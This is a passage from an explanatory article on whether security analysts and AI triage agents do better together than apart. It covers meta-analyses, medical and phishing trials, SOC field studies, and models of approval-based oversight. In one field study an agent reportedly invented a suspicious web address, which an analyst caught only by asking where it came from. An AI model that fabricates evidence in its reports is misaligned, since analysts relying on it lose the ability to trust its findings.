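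For this reason, the critics' own proposals keep some human approval. In Tidwell's, every agent goes through a stage in which a person approves each recommendation, and unusual requests still go to a human supervisor afterward. Nispel's agents at first only make suggestions, and gain freedom as they prove reliable. Most supporters of human in the loop already recommend something similar. The two sides still disagree mostly about how many actions count as unusual, and whether people who no longer handle the ordinary cases will stay skilled enough to judge the rest.

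Preset limits can give false assurance too. A board may take as much comfort from 300 untested rules as from an approver who never refuses. Green proposed making agencies produce evidence that their planned oversight works, and put it to public review, before they adopt an algorithm. Such evidence is easier to produce for preset limits than for human approval. It is much harder to predict how carefully an analyst will read the 130th prompt of the day than to apply a proposed rule to last year's incidents and count the machines it would have allowed an agent to isolate wrongly.

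## When a person and an AI together beat the better of the two

Researchers have tested for complementarity, the advantage that Krista Case claimed at Black Hat, in well over a hundred experiments, most of them outside security. On average, the person and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The exceptions are more useful to a SOC than the average, because they suggest what a pair needs to do better than either alone.

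### Different errors, and a way to choose between them

For a person and an AI together to beat the better of the two, they usually have to make different errors and have some way to tell whose judgment to follow in each case.

*Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with 25 decisions. Working alone, the AI gets 13 wrong and the person gets 15 wrong, but both are wrong on only five. The person is therefore right in eight of the 13 cases the AI gets wrong, and a pair that always followed whoever was right would make five errors instead of 13. If the person had also been wrong in all 13 cases, choosing between their answers could not have improved on the AI's result.

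Nobody chooses perfectly, so in the second half of the example the pair makes nine errors. It follows the person on three of those eight cases. It also solves three of the five cases that both got wrong on their own, because each knew something the other didn't. But it gets two cases wrong that the AI alone would have got right. Overall, the pair makes four fewer errors than the AI alone, a little under a third of the possible improvement.

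People and AIs make different errors either because they have different information or because they reason differently about the same information. In one of the experiments by Hemmer and colleagues, people estimated house prices with advice from an AI trained on tables of data. Some of them also saw a photograph of the house, which the AI did not, and this helped these pairs beat both the person alone and the AI alone. An analyst who knows that the company is changing its payroll provider has the same kind of advantage over an agent that doesn't know. But an analyst who reads only the agent's summary has less information than the agent, and can improve on its verdict only by reasoning better.

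When a person and an AI have the same information, the person may also count it twice. Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* describes a study of hundreds of radiologists by the economist Alex Moehring and others. The AI alone beat about three-quarters of the radiologists, but those with access to it did no better on average than those without. They changed their assessments in response to the AI, but gave it too little weight compared with their own judgment. They also tended to double-count evidence that both they and the AI had seen, such as a shadow on a scan. A security analyst can make the same mistake when an agent has read the same log. Moehring suggests that a slightly weaker AI might be a better partner if it draws on information the person hasn't seen.

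### Weighting each verdict by confidence

One way to decide whose judgment to follow is to leave the choice to a formula. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, had each member of a team give an answer and a level of confidence, without seeing the others' answers. In a SOC, a "malicious" verdict would count as a positive number and a "harmless" verdict as a negative one, and a more confident verdict would be a larger number. The formula multiplies each number by a weight and adds them up:

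score = *b* + *w*(person) × *x*(person) + *w*(AI) × *x*(AI)

It then converts the score into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^−score). The constant *b* and the weights come from past cases with known answers. A member gets a large weight if they are usually right and are more confident when right than when wrong. Fitting the weights together also lets the formula allow for members who tend to repeat each other's errors.

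Suppose the agent's weight is 2, the analyst's is 1 and *b* is zero. The agent judges an alert malicious with a confidence of 0.3, and the analyst judges it harmless with a confidence of 0.9. The score is (2 × 0.3) − (1 × 0.9) = −0.3, which gives a 43% chance that the alert is malicious, so the pair calls it harmless. If the agent's confidence had been 0.8, the score would have been 0.7 and the chance 67%, so the pair would have called it malicious.

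Yáñez and colleagues tested combining human and AI judgments with 171 neuroscience experts and three versions of Llama 2, a language model from Meta. The task was to tell the real summary of a neuroscience study from a copy with altered results. The models were slightly more accurate than the experts, but adding an expert improved all seven possible combinations of one or more models, so a weaker partner can still help. However, the researchers deliberately avoided the strongest models available, because a person can add less to a much better partner.

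In a SOC, the analyst has to judge each alert before seeing the agent's verdict, so the method takes as much of the analyst's time as triage without an agent. It also requires an agent that is less confident when it is wrong, and the models that Kelly and colleagues tested often failed with no sign of doubt. A SOC could probably use the method only for a small number of serious decisions.

A rule that takes less human work is to let the AI decide when it is confident and send the other cases to a person. Moehring said this may produce better results than having a person nominally review every case. This rule depends even more on the AI's confidence being accurate, because nobody checks the cases where the AI is confident and wrong.

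### The arithmetic of approving every alert

An approval prompt follows a different rule, under which an action goes ahead only if the agent proposes it and the analyst approves it. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi, 2026) models this rule mathematically. In its example, 2% of events are attacks, and the AI flags 98.4% of the attacks and 14.3% of the harmless events. Analysts confirm 90% of the real attacks they review and 5% of the false alarms. The AI acts by itself on any flagged event that nobody reviews.

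If *p* is the share of flagged events that the analyst reviews, the results are:

share of attacks stopped = 0.984 × (0.90*p* + 1 − *p*)

share of harmless events acted on = 0.143 × (0.05*p* + 1 − *p*)

In an example with 10,000 events, 200 are attacks. The AI flags about 197 of the attacks and 1,401 harmless events, so without review it misses three attacks and takes 1,401 needless actions. With full review, the analyst approves action against 177 attacks and 70 harmless events. Full review therefore misses about 20 more attacks but avoids about 1,330 needless actions, so it is better only if a missed attack does less than roughly 68 times as much harm as a needless action.

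If a needless action is an account lock that wastes half an hour, 68 of them waste 34 hours, and a real intrusion will often waste more than that. Review looks slightly worse if we count the analyst's time. At three minutes each, 1,598 reviews take 80 hours, which lowers the break-even point to about 30 hours per missed attack. But if the action is to isolate a server and each mistake wastes 20 hours, the break-even point is over 1,300 hours, and approval could easily be worthwhile.

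Under this rule the analyst can only remove actions, never add them, so the pair cannot find an attack that the AI missed. Suppose the analyst also checks the 8,402 events that the AI dismissed, and is as accurate on those as on the flagged ones. The analyst finds nearly all of the three missed attacks, but also acts on about 420 harmless events. There are then four possible arrangements:

| Arrangement | Attacks stopped, of 200 | Needless actions | Events the analyst checks |
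|---|---|---|---|
| AI acts on everything it flags | 197 | 1,401 | 0 |
| Analyst must approve each action | 177 | 70 | 1,598 |
| Analyst decides on every event, flagged or dismissed | 180 | 490 | 10,000 |
| AI acts on everything it flags, and analyst checks what it dismissed | almost 200 | 1,821 | 8,402 |

In the third arrangement, the analyst decides every case with the same accuracy whatever the AI concluded, so the result is the same as if the analyst had worked alone.

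Leaving aside the analyst's time, approval is the best of the four arrangements if a missed attack does less harm than 68 needless actions. If it does more harm than about 146, the best arrangement is to let the AI act and have the analyst search what it dismissed. Between those figures, the AI does better without an analyst. So whether a SOC gets complementarity from the same AI and the same analyst can depend on where it puts the analyst and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

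Searching the dismissed events here leads to many needless actions for each attack found because the AI misses so few attacks. If it missed 50 of the 200 attacks, the analyst could find 45 of them, with about nine needless actions for each one found. A SOC therefore has to know how many attacks its agent misses before it can decide where its analysts should look.

All these figures come from a simulation with illustrative numbers, and Aljumaily and colleagues have not tested the model on data from a real SOC. The model assumes the analyst's errors are independent of the AI's. In practice, the attacks the AI misses are probably subtle, so an analyst looking at the same evidence would find fewer than 90% of them. The model also assumes the analyst is as accurate on the last alert of the shift as on the first.

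The model's most important assumption is that the AI acts successfully on every flagged event that nobody reviews. If its automatic actions stopped only 90% of the attacks they were aimed at, while approved actions always worked, the AI alone would stop 177 attacks, the same as with full review. In many SOCs, an unreviewed alert sits in the queue and nothing is done about it, so reviewing more alerts always stops more attacks. The model's argument against full review therefore applies only where the AI acts automatically on unreviewed alerts.

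Aljumaily and colleagues conclude that the best amount of review lies somewhere between none and all. Their model assumes that the analyst picks alerts at random, and under that assumption their formulas don't support the conclusion. Each extra review brings the same average gain and loss as the one before, so if reviewing one alert is worthwhile, reviewing all of them is too. Partial review can be best when an analyst's time becomes scarcer as the queue grows, or when the SOC can identify the alerts on which a person is most likely to help. The researchers note that reviewing alerts in order of priority would generally be better than choosing them at random.

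### What the experiments found on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest review of the older evidence. It combines 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. The effect sizes are given as Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, with a correction for small samples. A positive *g* means that the pair did better.

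| Comparison | Hedges' *g* |
|---|---|
| Pair against the person alone | +0.64 |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| Same, for tasks of deciding | −0.27 |
| Same, for tasks of creating | +0.19 |
| Same, where the person was better alone | +0.46 |
| Same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |

People usually did better with AI than without it, but the pair usually did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The difference of −0.23 is small by the usual standards (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

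In a deciding task, people choose from a fixed set of options, as an analyst does in alert triage. In a creating task, they produce something open-ended, such as a text or an image. Writing an incident report would count as a creating task. The estimated gain on creating tasks is based on only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance, although the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

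Whether the person or the AI was better alone mattered more. In one set of experiments that the review describes, people used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the pair 69%. When it was to identify birds in photographs, the AI alone was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time and the pair 90%.

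Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. The two examples fit that explanation. If the person and the AI made unrelated errors, at least one of them would have been right on about 88% of the hotel reviews and 95% of the birds, which would have left plenty of room for improvement in both tasks. But people were only slightly better than chance at spotting fake reviews, so they had little basis for overruling the AI.

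This counts against having an analyst approve the agent's decisions in any triage where the agent is already better than the analyst. But in more than 95% of the human–AI systems in the review, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of the task. Those pairs did slightly better than the better of the two alone (*g* = 0.22), but that estimate comes from just four effect sizes and the gain could be chance. The review is therefore much better evidence about people who check an AI's answers than about other ways of sharing the work.

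Most of the experiments also predate today's language models. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on people supervising AI, points out that the review found no overall gain or loss among its studies from 2022 and 2023. A newer analysis by the review's researchers suggests, however, that the losses have not disappeared as AI has improved. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers only generative AI, which produces text or images, and draws on an almost entirely different set of studies. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), but worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone (*g* = −0.35).

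That second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes, because the other experiments didn't measure the AI alone. When the researchers left out eight experiments with unusual results, the loss shrank to −0.20 but remained statistically significant. AI agents did nearly all the searching and data extraction, and the researchers checked only small samples, so some entries may be wrong. But it would take many errors in the same direction to turn a loss of this size into a gain.

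The newer analysis also found better results where the person and the AI divided the labour. Those experiments may have differed in other ways, so dividing the labour may not have caused the improvement, but the theory gives a reason to expect that it would help. If an agent searches the logs while an analyst phones the account's owner to ask about a strange login, each contributes something the other lacks, and neither has to judge the other's work.

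### Whether people could learn to do better

One criticism of this research is that participants had no chance to learn when the AI was reliable. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 review. The typical study had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice, and didn't tell participants the right answer after each case. Only ten of the 74 papers included any conditions with such feedback.

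Without feedback, pairs tended to do worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.17). With feedback, *g* was +0.12, though neither effect differed clearly from zero. The contrast was larger when the AI also explained its answers. Explanations were associated with a clear loss without feedback (−0.31) and a gain with it (0.30), but the gain was based on only 24 effect sizes, with a plausible range of −0.18 to 0.48.

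An explanation can sound equally convincing whether the AI is right or wrong, so it makes sense that people need to see outcomes before they can tell which explanations to believe. But no study in the set deliberately gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, and Berger and colleagues say such experiments are needed to establish the cause. Their results are a reason not to assume that people will always be poor partners for an AI, but they do not show that training would fix the problem.

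A SOC also gets poor feedback in its ordinary work. An analyst who wrongly approves an account lock will get a complaint from the account's owner within the hour. But if the analyst wrongly agrees that an alert is harmless, the intrusion may come to light weeks later or never, and nobody may connect it with that alert. Learning from daily work could therefore make analysts more reluctant to act without making them better at recognizing attacks. Practice on old incidents, with the agent's original verdicts and the true outcomes, would give faster and more balanced feedback.

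### Conversation instead of a finished answer

The best recent evidence for complementarity comes from people who could question the AI. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analyzed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a language model. Working alone, people answered 55.5% of questions correctly, OpenAI's GPT-4o 71%, and Meta's much smaller Llama-3.1-8B 39%. Working with GPT-4o raised people's scores by about 24 percentage points, so the pairs did better than GPT-4o alone. Working with Llama raised them by 16 points, even though Llama was worse than the average person.

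People also improved on questions that the AI could not solve by itself, so they weren't just copying its answers. They might have used the AI to clarify a question or check one step, and then worked out the rest. These questions are like the five cases in the 25-decision example that neither partner could solve alone.

Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same analysis to an older experiment in which 1,621 people saw an AI's answer and explanation but could not reply. These pairs did better than people alone almost entirely because people followed the AI when it was right. They achieved only 21% to 38% of the gain available from always following whichever partner was right. On every question the AI got wrong, people with the AI did worse than people without it.

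The two experiments used different tasks and different AIs, so comparing them doesn't prove that conversation made the difference. But an approval prompt, which the analyst can only accept or refuse, is much closer to the second experiment. Letting the analyst ask the agent why it ruled out a harmless cause, or tell it to check another log, is closer to the first. These exchanges take longer than pressing a button, so a SOC couldn't have them for thousands of alerts a day. The experiments also used older models, and a person who is right about half the time would probably add less to a much stronger one.

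### Doctors with a capable AI

Among the recent trials, medicine is the closest comparison to security work, because the participants are trained professionals who make consequential decisions from incomplete evidence. A 2024 trial was the first sign that a capable AI might not help them much. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 doctors worked through written cases, and those with access to a language model scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning, against 74% for those with ordinary resources. The model, GPT-4, scored 16 points higher on its own than the doctors with ordinary resources. It is now several generations old.

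A better way of working together narrowed the gap between the pairs and the AI alone. *From Tool to Teammate* reports a randomized trial in which 70 clinicians used a version of GPT set up for collaboration. The clinician and the AI each made a diagnosis independently, and the AI then summarized where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when it gave its opinion second, compared with 75% using traditional resources. The AI alone scored 90%. The difference between the AI and the pairs was not statistically significant, so the trial doesn't show whether the clinicians made the AI's diagnoses better or worse.

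*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 46 doctors who treat skin conditions. For each of 16 questions, the doctors gave an answer, saw the answer and sources from an AI called CORA, and then kept or changed their own answer. Across 736 decisions, their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts imply that CORA alone was right in 644 cases, or 87.5%. The doctors avoided 31 of CORA's errors by keeping their own right answers, but they gave a wrong final answer in 67 cases where CORA was right, mostly because they kept their own wrong answers. The pairs therefore gave 644 + 31 − 67 = 608 right answers, 36 fewer than CORA alone.

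The doctor, CORA or both were right in 692 cases (94%), so their errors differed enough that the pair could have beaten the better of the two. The doctors had trouble knowing whom to follow. They relied partly on CORA's sources, which was reasonable, because CORA was right more often when the sources supported its answer. When CORA was right and the doctor had been wrong, doctors switched to its answer 77% of the time if they thought a source supported it, and 34% of the time if they didn't. But sources that seemed to support CORA also led doctors to abandon right answers. When CORA was wrong and the doctor had been right, doctors kept their answer in only 8 of 23 cases if they thought a source supported CORA's, compared with 23 of 25 if they didn't.

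Those last numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign good and bad sources at random. If the pattern holds, a security agent that attaches log entries to its verdicts would help an analyst accept the correct ones but also make some of the wrong ones harder to reject. A log entry can involve the right account and hour without showing that an attacker was responsible.

The newest of these trials used a stronger model and found the same gap. In *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026), 101 doctors wrote plans for cases that general doctors would normally refer to a specialist. Doctors with access to GPT-5.4 wrote better plans than doctors without AI, but scored below the leading models alone. Some barely used the AI, and those who did use it exchanged fewer than two messages with it per case on average. They also left out many good recommendations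 it gave them.

The researchers then calculated that if the doctors had added all the AI's recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have beaten both the doctors' own plans and the AI's answers in those conversations. Most of the serious errors that AI models made on these cases were omissions, so a second list filled gaps in the first. In a SOC, the same approach would suit the list of things to check in an investigation. Checking a lead from the agent that goes nowhere takes a few minutes, and another lead might reveal an account that the analyst had overlooked. The approach would suit containment much less well, because taking every action that either the analyst or the agent proposed would include the mistakes of both.

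## What experiments with security analysts show

In the most detailed trial of an AI agent in security, the agent made analysts much faster and more accurate. Going by the published numbers, the agent would have scored slightly higher without the analysts, though the paper doesn't make this comparison. Most other security studies tested people with and without AI but never the AI alone, so they can't show whether the same is true elsewhere.

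### Microsoft's phishing trial

In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested a Microsoft agent that triages the emails employees report as suspicious. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent. The participants were 167 security analysts from outside the company, after he excluded 13 who scored below 40%. Each judged whether 25 real emails were malicious or harmless, using screenshots, the text of each message and its attachments. Pay depended on speed and accuracy, and spotting a malicious email earned four times as many points as clearing a harmless one.

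Bono randomly assigned the analysts to three groups. The 52 in the control group saw their emails in random order, with no mention of AI. The 56 in the "aware" group first saw the emails that the agent judged malicious. For every email, they also saw the agent's verdict and a short explanation, and they knew roughly how often such verdicts are right. The 59 in the "blind" group got the same sorted queue without knowing that an agent had sorted it.

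The agent had judged all 93 emails in the collection correctly, including 11 malicious ones, which left no mistakes for analysts to catch, so Bono planted some. For instance, a fake Microsoft 365 message got a "harmless" verdict and the explanation from a genuine one. In each queue of 25 emails, the agent appeared to catch four of five malicious emails and raise one false alarm. That gave it precision and recall of 80%, close to what Microsoft measures on large samples.

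The aware analysts judged all 25 emails. In the commercial product, however, analysts see only the emails that the agent judges "malicious", and the agent's decision stands for the others. Bono calculated the main results as if the aware analysts had worked this way. On that basis, an analyst with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as one without it.

The top figure assumes an agent that makes no mistakes. With 80% precision and recall, it falls to 5.0, which is probably more realistic. It falls to 3.1 if malicious emails also make up 20% of reports instead of the 12% in Microsoft's sample. In every case, sorting the queue accounted for 78% to 87% of the gain, and the verdicts and explanations accounted for the rest. When 88 of every 100 reported emails are harmless, an analyst who reads them all spends most of the day on harmless ones, so most of the benefit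 came from leaving the analyst out of most decisions.

### The agent without the analyst

Accuracy improved too. In this table, the two rows for the agent alone are an inference from the trial's design, not results that Bono reports:

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts alone | 0.42 | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| Analysts with an error-free agent | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Error-free agent alone (inferred) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
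| Analysts with an 80% agent | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| 80% agent alone (inferred) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

In both cases the pair beat the analysts alone but not the agent alone, which is augmentation without complementarity. The pair could not have beaten the agent in the first case, because an analyst who disagrees with an error-free agent is always wrong. The second case is more informative. Suppose employees report 100 emails, 20 of them malicious. The 80% agent catches 16 and raises four false alarms. At the rates in the trial, analysts who review these 20 alerts confirm about 14 of the 16 malicious emails and clear about two of the four false alarms. The review therefore removes about two false alarms but also dismisses about two malicious emails that the agent caught.

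That is a good exchange only if a false alarm does as much harm as a missed phishing email. Bono weighted malicious emails four times as heavily in scoring. In the model by Aljumaily and colleagues, approval prevented far more needless actions for each attack missed as a result, because the AI in that model raised many more false alarms.

The gap between 0.77 and 0.80 is small, and the paper reports no test of whether it could be due to chance. The pair's score is an average over many analysts, while the agent's comes from a single calculation. The collection included only 11 malicious emails. Bono constructed the agent's errors, so real errors could be easier or harder to spot. The analysts came from outside Microsoft and probably knew less about its business than its own staff do. The trial is better evidence that review didn't help much than that it did harm.

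### Trust in a "harmless" verdict

Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts (the aware group) missed 46% of the malicious emails it had wrongly cleared, compared with 17% in the control group. The order of the queue may explain some of that difference, because the aware group reached these emails after the flagged ones, among many harmless messages. Results from the blind group, which had the same order but no verdicts, could have separated the effect of the order from that of the verdicts, but the paper reports this miss rate only for the aware and control groups.

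The "malicious" verdicts had much less influence. Aware analysts confirmed 88% of the correct ones, and the control group, which never saw the verdicts, judged 82% of the same emails malicious. When the agent raised a false alarm, 54% of aware analysts judged the email malicious, compared with 48% of the control group. Neither difference was statistically significant. Bono reasonably concludes that analysts don't rubber-stamp "malicious" verdicts, but accepting more than half of the false alarms is not a strong check.

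He also concludes, less convincingly, that analysts gain little by reading the emails the agent has cleared, since they will mostly agree with it. Of the 100 reported emails, the agent clears 80, and four of those are malicious. By the trial's rates, aware analysts who read all 80 would find about two of the four and wrongly flag about 11 harmless ones. Some companies would decide that finding two phishing emails doesn't justify the false alarms and the reading time, but one that has recently lost an account to phishing might decide that it does.

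If the verdict were hidden, these analysts would find more of the attacks, about three of the four, but they would also flag about 27 harmless emails. Aware analysts agreed with 86% of the agent's correct "harmless" verdicts, while the control group cleared only 65% of the same emails. Trusting the agent let attacks through, but it prevented even more false alarms.

### Longer investigations, with and without AI

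The Cloud Security Alliance (2025), an industry association, tested a platform from Dropzone AI on investigations that take longer than the quick yes-or-no decisions of phishing triage. It randomly assigned 148 people with varying experience to investigate two alerts by hand or with the platform. One alert was about a storage bucket on Amazon's cloud, and the other was about failed logins to Microsoft accounts. People with the platform finished the first alert 45% faster and the second 61% faster, and were 22% and 29% more accurate. Reports from people who worked by hand became 27% less detailed over the course of the study, while the AI group's reports stayed as detailed or became slightly more so.

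The Cloud Security Alliance says that Dropzone supported its study, *Beyond the Hype* (2025), but had no influence on the content. A bigger problem is that the study has no score for the platform alone. The graders compared each answer with an expert's model of a thorough investigation. Software can produce thorough notes in seconds, so a participant might have scored well by passing on what the platform found. *Beyond the Hype* also reports that 94% of participants felt more positive about AI in security after using it. This is some evidence of how easily a SOC could introduce such a tool, but little evidence of what the person contributes.

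*SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI agent without human analysts. Researchers at Amazon Web Services replayed attacks in test cloud accounts, based on 129 past incident patterns, and had their own agent investigate 794 cases. The agent recognized 97.1% of the 475 real attacks and dismissed 73.4% of the 319 false alarms. The researchers estimate that experienced analysts recognize 85–90% of attacks and dismiss 70–80% of false alarms.

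The estimate for people comes from the records of working SOCs, where analysts handled different incidents under time pressure, so it doesn't show that the agent would beat them on the same cases. The figure for false alarms is also in some doubt, because the paper's results by type of attack add up to 219 dismissals out of 319, or 69%. That would put the agent just below the human range instead of inside it.

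Some results suggest that an analyst could have helped this agent. It dismissed only 48% of the false alarms about malicious files, because it worked from a log of cloud activity that doesn't record what happens inside each machine. An analyst who could inspect the machine would have information that the agent lacked. Beyond the alert itself, the agent also found only 18% to 42% of the evidence that experts expected from a good investigation, depending on the type of attack. But Begimher and colleagues didn't test an analyst and the agent working together, and they list collaboration between people and agents as future work.

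The evidence on writing is more encouraging. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Kramer and others in which 18 analysts worked with 50 real incidents. Summaries written by AI alone often left out critical details or got facts wrong, while summaries that analysts wrote with AI could take less effort and were more readable and consistent. This fits Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that results were better on creation tasks than on decision tasks.

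### How much analysts disagree

A comparison with "the analyst alone" also depends on who the analyst is. Ghifiardi and Rachman (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, had analysts at an Indonesian telecommunications company triage old alerts without seeing the original verdicts. Three of them worked through the same 2,000 alerts, about half of which the SOC had originally judged to be threats:

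| | Share escalated | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst 1 | 62% | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Analyst 2 | 17% | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Analyst 4 | 24% | 0.51 | 0.25 |

Their agreement was no better than chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, averaged −0.02 among the three.

This is an extreme result from a small side study, and the conditions explain part of it. Sessions lasted about 45 minutes, which leaves less than a second and a half per alert, so the analysts can't have investigated each one. Only 14% of Analyst 2's escalations were right, compared with about half if alerts had been picked at random. Carelessness alone wouldn't produce a rate that low, so this analyst probably had a different idea of what deserves escalation. The "right" answers were only the verdicts of earlier analysts. On two other sets of alerts, which AI models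 had selected, pairs of analysts agreed moderately, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.42.

More time and evidence probably help. The engineers who prepared the answers for SIR-Bench had three to eight years of incident response experience and full records of each case. They agreed on 94% of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.87.

Even so, the choice of analyst can decide the outcome of a test. The F1 scores of the three telecommunications analysts work out to 0.89, 0.07 and 0.34. An agent with a score of 0.60 would have looked much worse than the first analyst and much better than the other two. A SOC that tests an agent against one or two of its own staff may learn more about those people than about the agent. It also can't assume their past verdicts are correct when it grades the agent.

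### Agents in working SOCs

Controlled trials leave out interruptions, colleagues and what analysts know about their own organization. Microsoft's researchers have looked for effects in live operations. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) found that adopting generative AI was associated with 30% shorter incident resolution times in the third month, with no clear change before that. *Generative AI in Live Operations* (Bono, Grana and colleagues, 2025) found 23% fewer alerts per incident and 68% fewer reopened incidents, although at least one of its checks gave a weaker result that could be due to chance.

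Both papers say they can't establish cause. A company that buys AI for its SOC may be hiring analysts or replacing old software in the same months. The number of reopened incidents is also an ambiguous measure. It falls if analysts judge more incidents correctly the first time, but also if they wrongly close incidents and never look at them again.

Two researchers worked as analysts in a university SOC for 14 months and built an agent to help with the work. The agent could look up evidence and draft a report but couldn't change any system. In an early test, the two researchers handled eight tickets twice each, once by hand and once with the agent. Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou report in *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps* that the work took about 40% less time with the agent.

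The order made a big difference, because a second look at the same ticket is quicker. The published times show a saving of 56% when the agent was used second, but only 4% when it was used first. On first looks alone, tickets took an average of about ten minutes with the agent and 16 without it. That difference is close to the reported saving, but it compares four tickets with four different ones, and the people who timed the work had also built the tool.

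One of the SOC's tickets shows how a person can improve on an agent. An alert warned of SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into a web request. The agent called it malicious and recommended isolating the server. The analyst told the agent to look at the traffic, and it found that the word "Reverse" in an image's file name had set off the alert. It changed its verdict to a likely false alarm. If the agent had been able to isolate servers by itself, it would have cut off one of the university's servers because of that file name.

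From late April to July 2026, six experienced analysts used a later version of the agent on 108 tickets they chose themselves. Banstola and colleagues compared the agent's drafts with the reports the analysts filed. The analysts kept at least some of the draft's text on 91% of tickets but agreed with its verdict on only 67%. Analysts can reuse an agent's work without accepting its judgment, and a vendor's figure for "adoption" could measure either one.

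According to the published counts, the analysts changed 36 of the agent's verdicts and made 34 of them less serious. They often had good reason. The agent's verdict was uncertain for 15 alerts about a kind of software that opens a tunnel out of the network, which would look suspicious in many companies. The analysts knew that students run such software all the time, and closed the alerts as harmless. In seven cases, analysts changed the verdict from "malicious" to "harmless". The researchers considered one of these a clear mistake by the agent and the other six matters of judgment.

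The same counts imply that analysts accepted all 38 of the agent's "harmless" verdicts. All 38 may have been right, but nobody independently checked them. This is a concern because analysts in the phishing trial who saw the verdict missed the most when it was "harmless". The 67% therefore doesn't measure the agent's accuracy, and the study can't show whether the analysts' changes improved the verdicts overall.

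Analysts hardly used the agent in the first four weeks, when it handled 1.4% of tickets. The researchers then made it attach a screenshot of every lookup, and in the last four weeks it handled 48%. They also made other changes during that time, but they noticed the analysts' attitude shift right after adding the screenshots. A screenshot proves that the agent didn't invent a result, but not that it interpreted the result correctly, and the doctors studied by Chanda and colleagues were more easily misled when a source seemed to support the AI's answer. The agent once invented a suspicious web address, and the analyst found out only by asking where it came from.

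The three heaviest users estimated that the agent saved them 30% to 50% of their time, but nobody had timed their work without it. One of them had estimated that a routine ticket took eight minutes by hand and a complex one 20 to 30. With the agent, that user took a median of 21 minutes per ticket.

### Which designs can test complementarity

What a study can show depends on which of the three (analyst, agent and pair) it measures on the same cases:

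| What the study compares | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Analysts with AI and analysts without it | Augmentation |
| An agent alone and analysts alone | Which is better alone |
| Several forms of AI assistance | Which form works best |
| Analysts alone, the agent alone, and the two together | Complementarity |

The Cloud Security Alliance's trial and Microsoft's live-operations studies are of the first kind, and the Microsoft studies have the added weakness that the AI was not assigned at random. The phishing trial was also designed this way. It allows a test of complementarity only because Bono fixed the agent's verdicts in advance and published enough information to calculate the agent's score.

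*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) compares forms of AI assistance. Twelve analysts and 12 graduate students triaged simulated alerts with AI advice. They were right 65% of the time when the advice came with only a confidence level, and 82% when they could also open a written explanation. The comparison is useful to interface designers, but the study had no group working without AI and gives no score for the AI alone, so either or both might have done better than 82%.

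Comparing an agent with people can at least show whether they fail at different things. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) reports that the strongest agent working alone on challenges from a live hacking contest earned 4,900 points, enough for second place among the top ten human teams, for $96 in model fees. Some challenges were hard for people but easy for agents, and some were the reverse. A good combination of people and agents might therefore have done better than either alone, although breaking into systems in a contest is a different job from deciding whether an alert is real.

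None of these security studies set out to compare people alone, AI alone and the two together, but studies in other fields have. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people and a language model made stock decisions separately, each with recommendations from a conventional formula. In a third condition, people decided after seeing the model's suggestion. The goods and demand were the same in all three conditions, and the pairs scored about 10% higher than the better of the two alone.

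Ndichu and colleagues judged in 2026 that the evidence doesn't yet support fully autonomous AI decisions in security-critical SOC work. That is fair, but there is just as little evidence that a human approver improves those decisions, since a study that could show whether AI can safely decide alone would usually also show whether an approver helps.

A large SOC could run such a test itself by dividing incoming alerts at random into two batches. Analysts would triage the first batch without AI, while the agent judged the same alerts without showing them its verdicts. They would triage the second batch with the agent's verdicts visible. Experts who had seen none of the verdicts would then determine the correct answers, including for a sample of the alerts that both analyst and agent had closed. Without that sample, the test would miss the false negatives that analyst and agent share.

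A small experiment would contain few genuine misses. An agent as good as the one in SIR-Bench misses about 3% of attacks, so a queue of five attacks would include a miss only about one time in seven. Researchers can plant errors, as Bono did, or collect many alerts. The SOC should also decide beforehand how many false alarms it would accept to catch one more attack.

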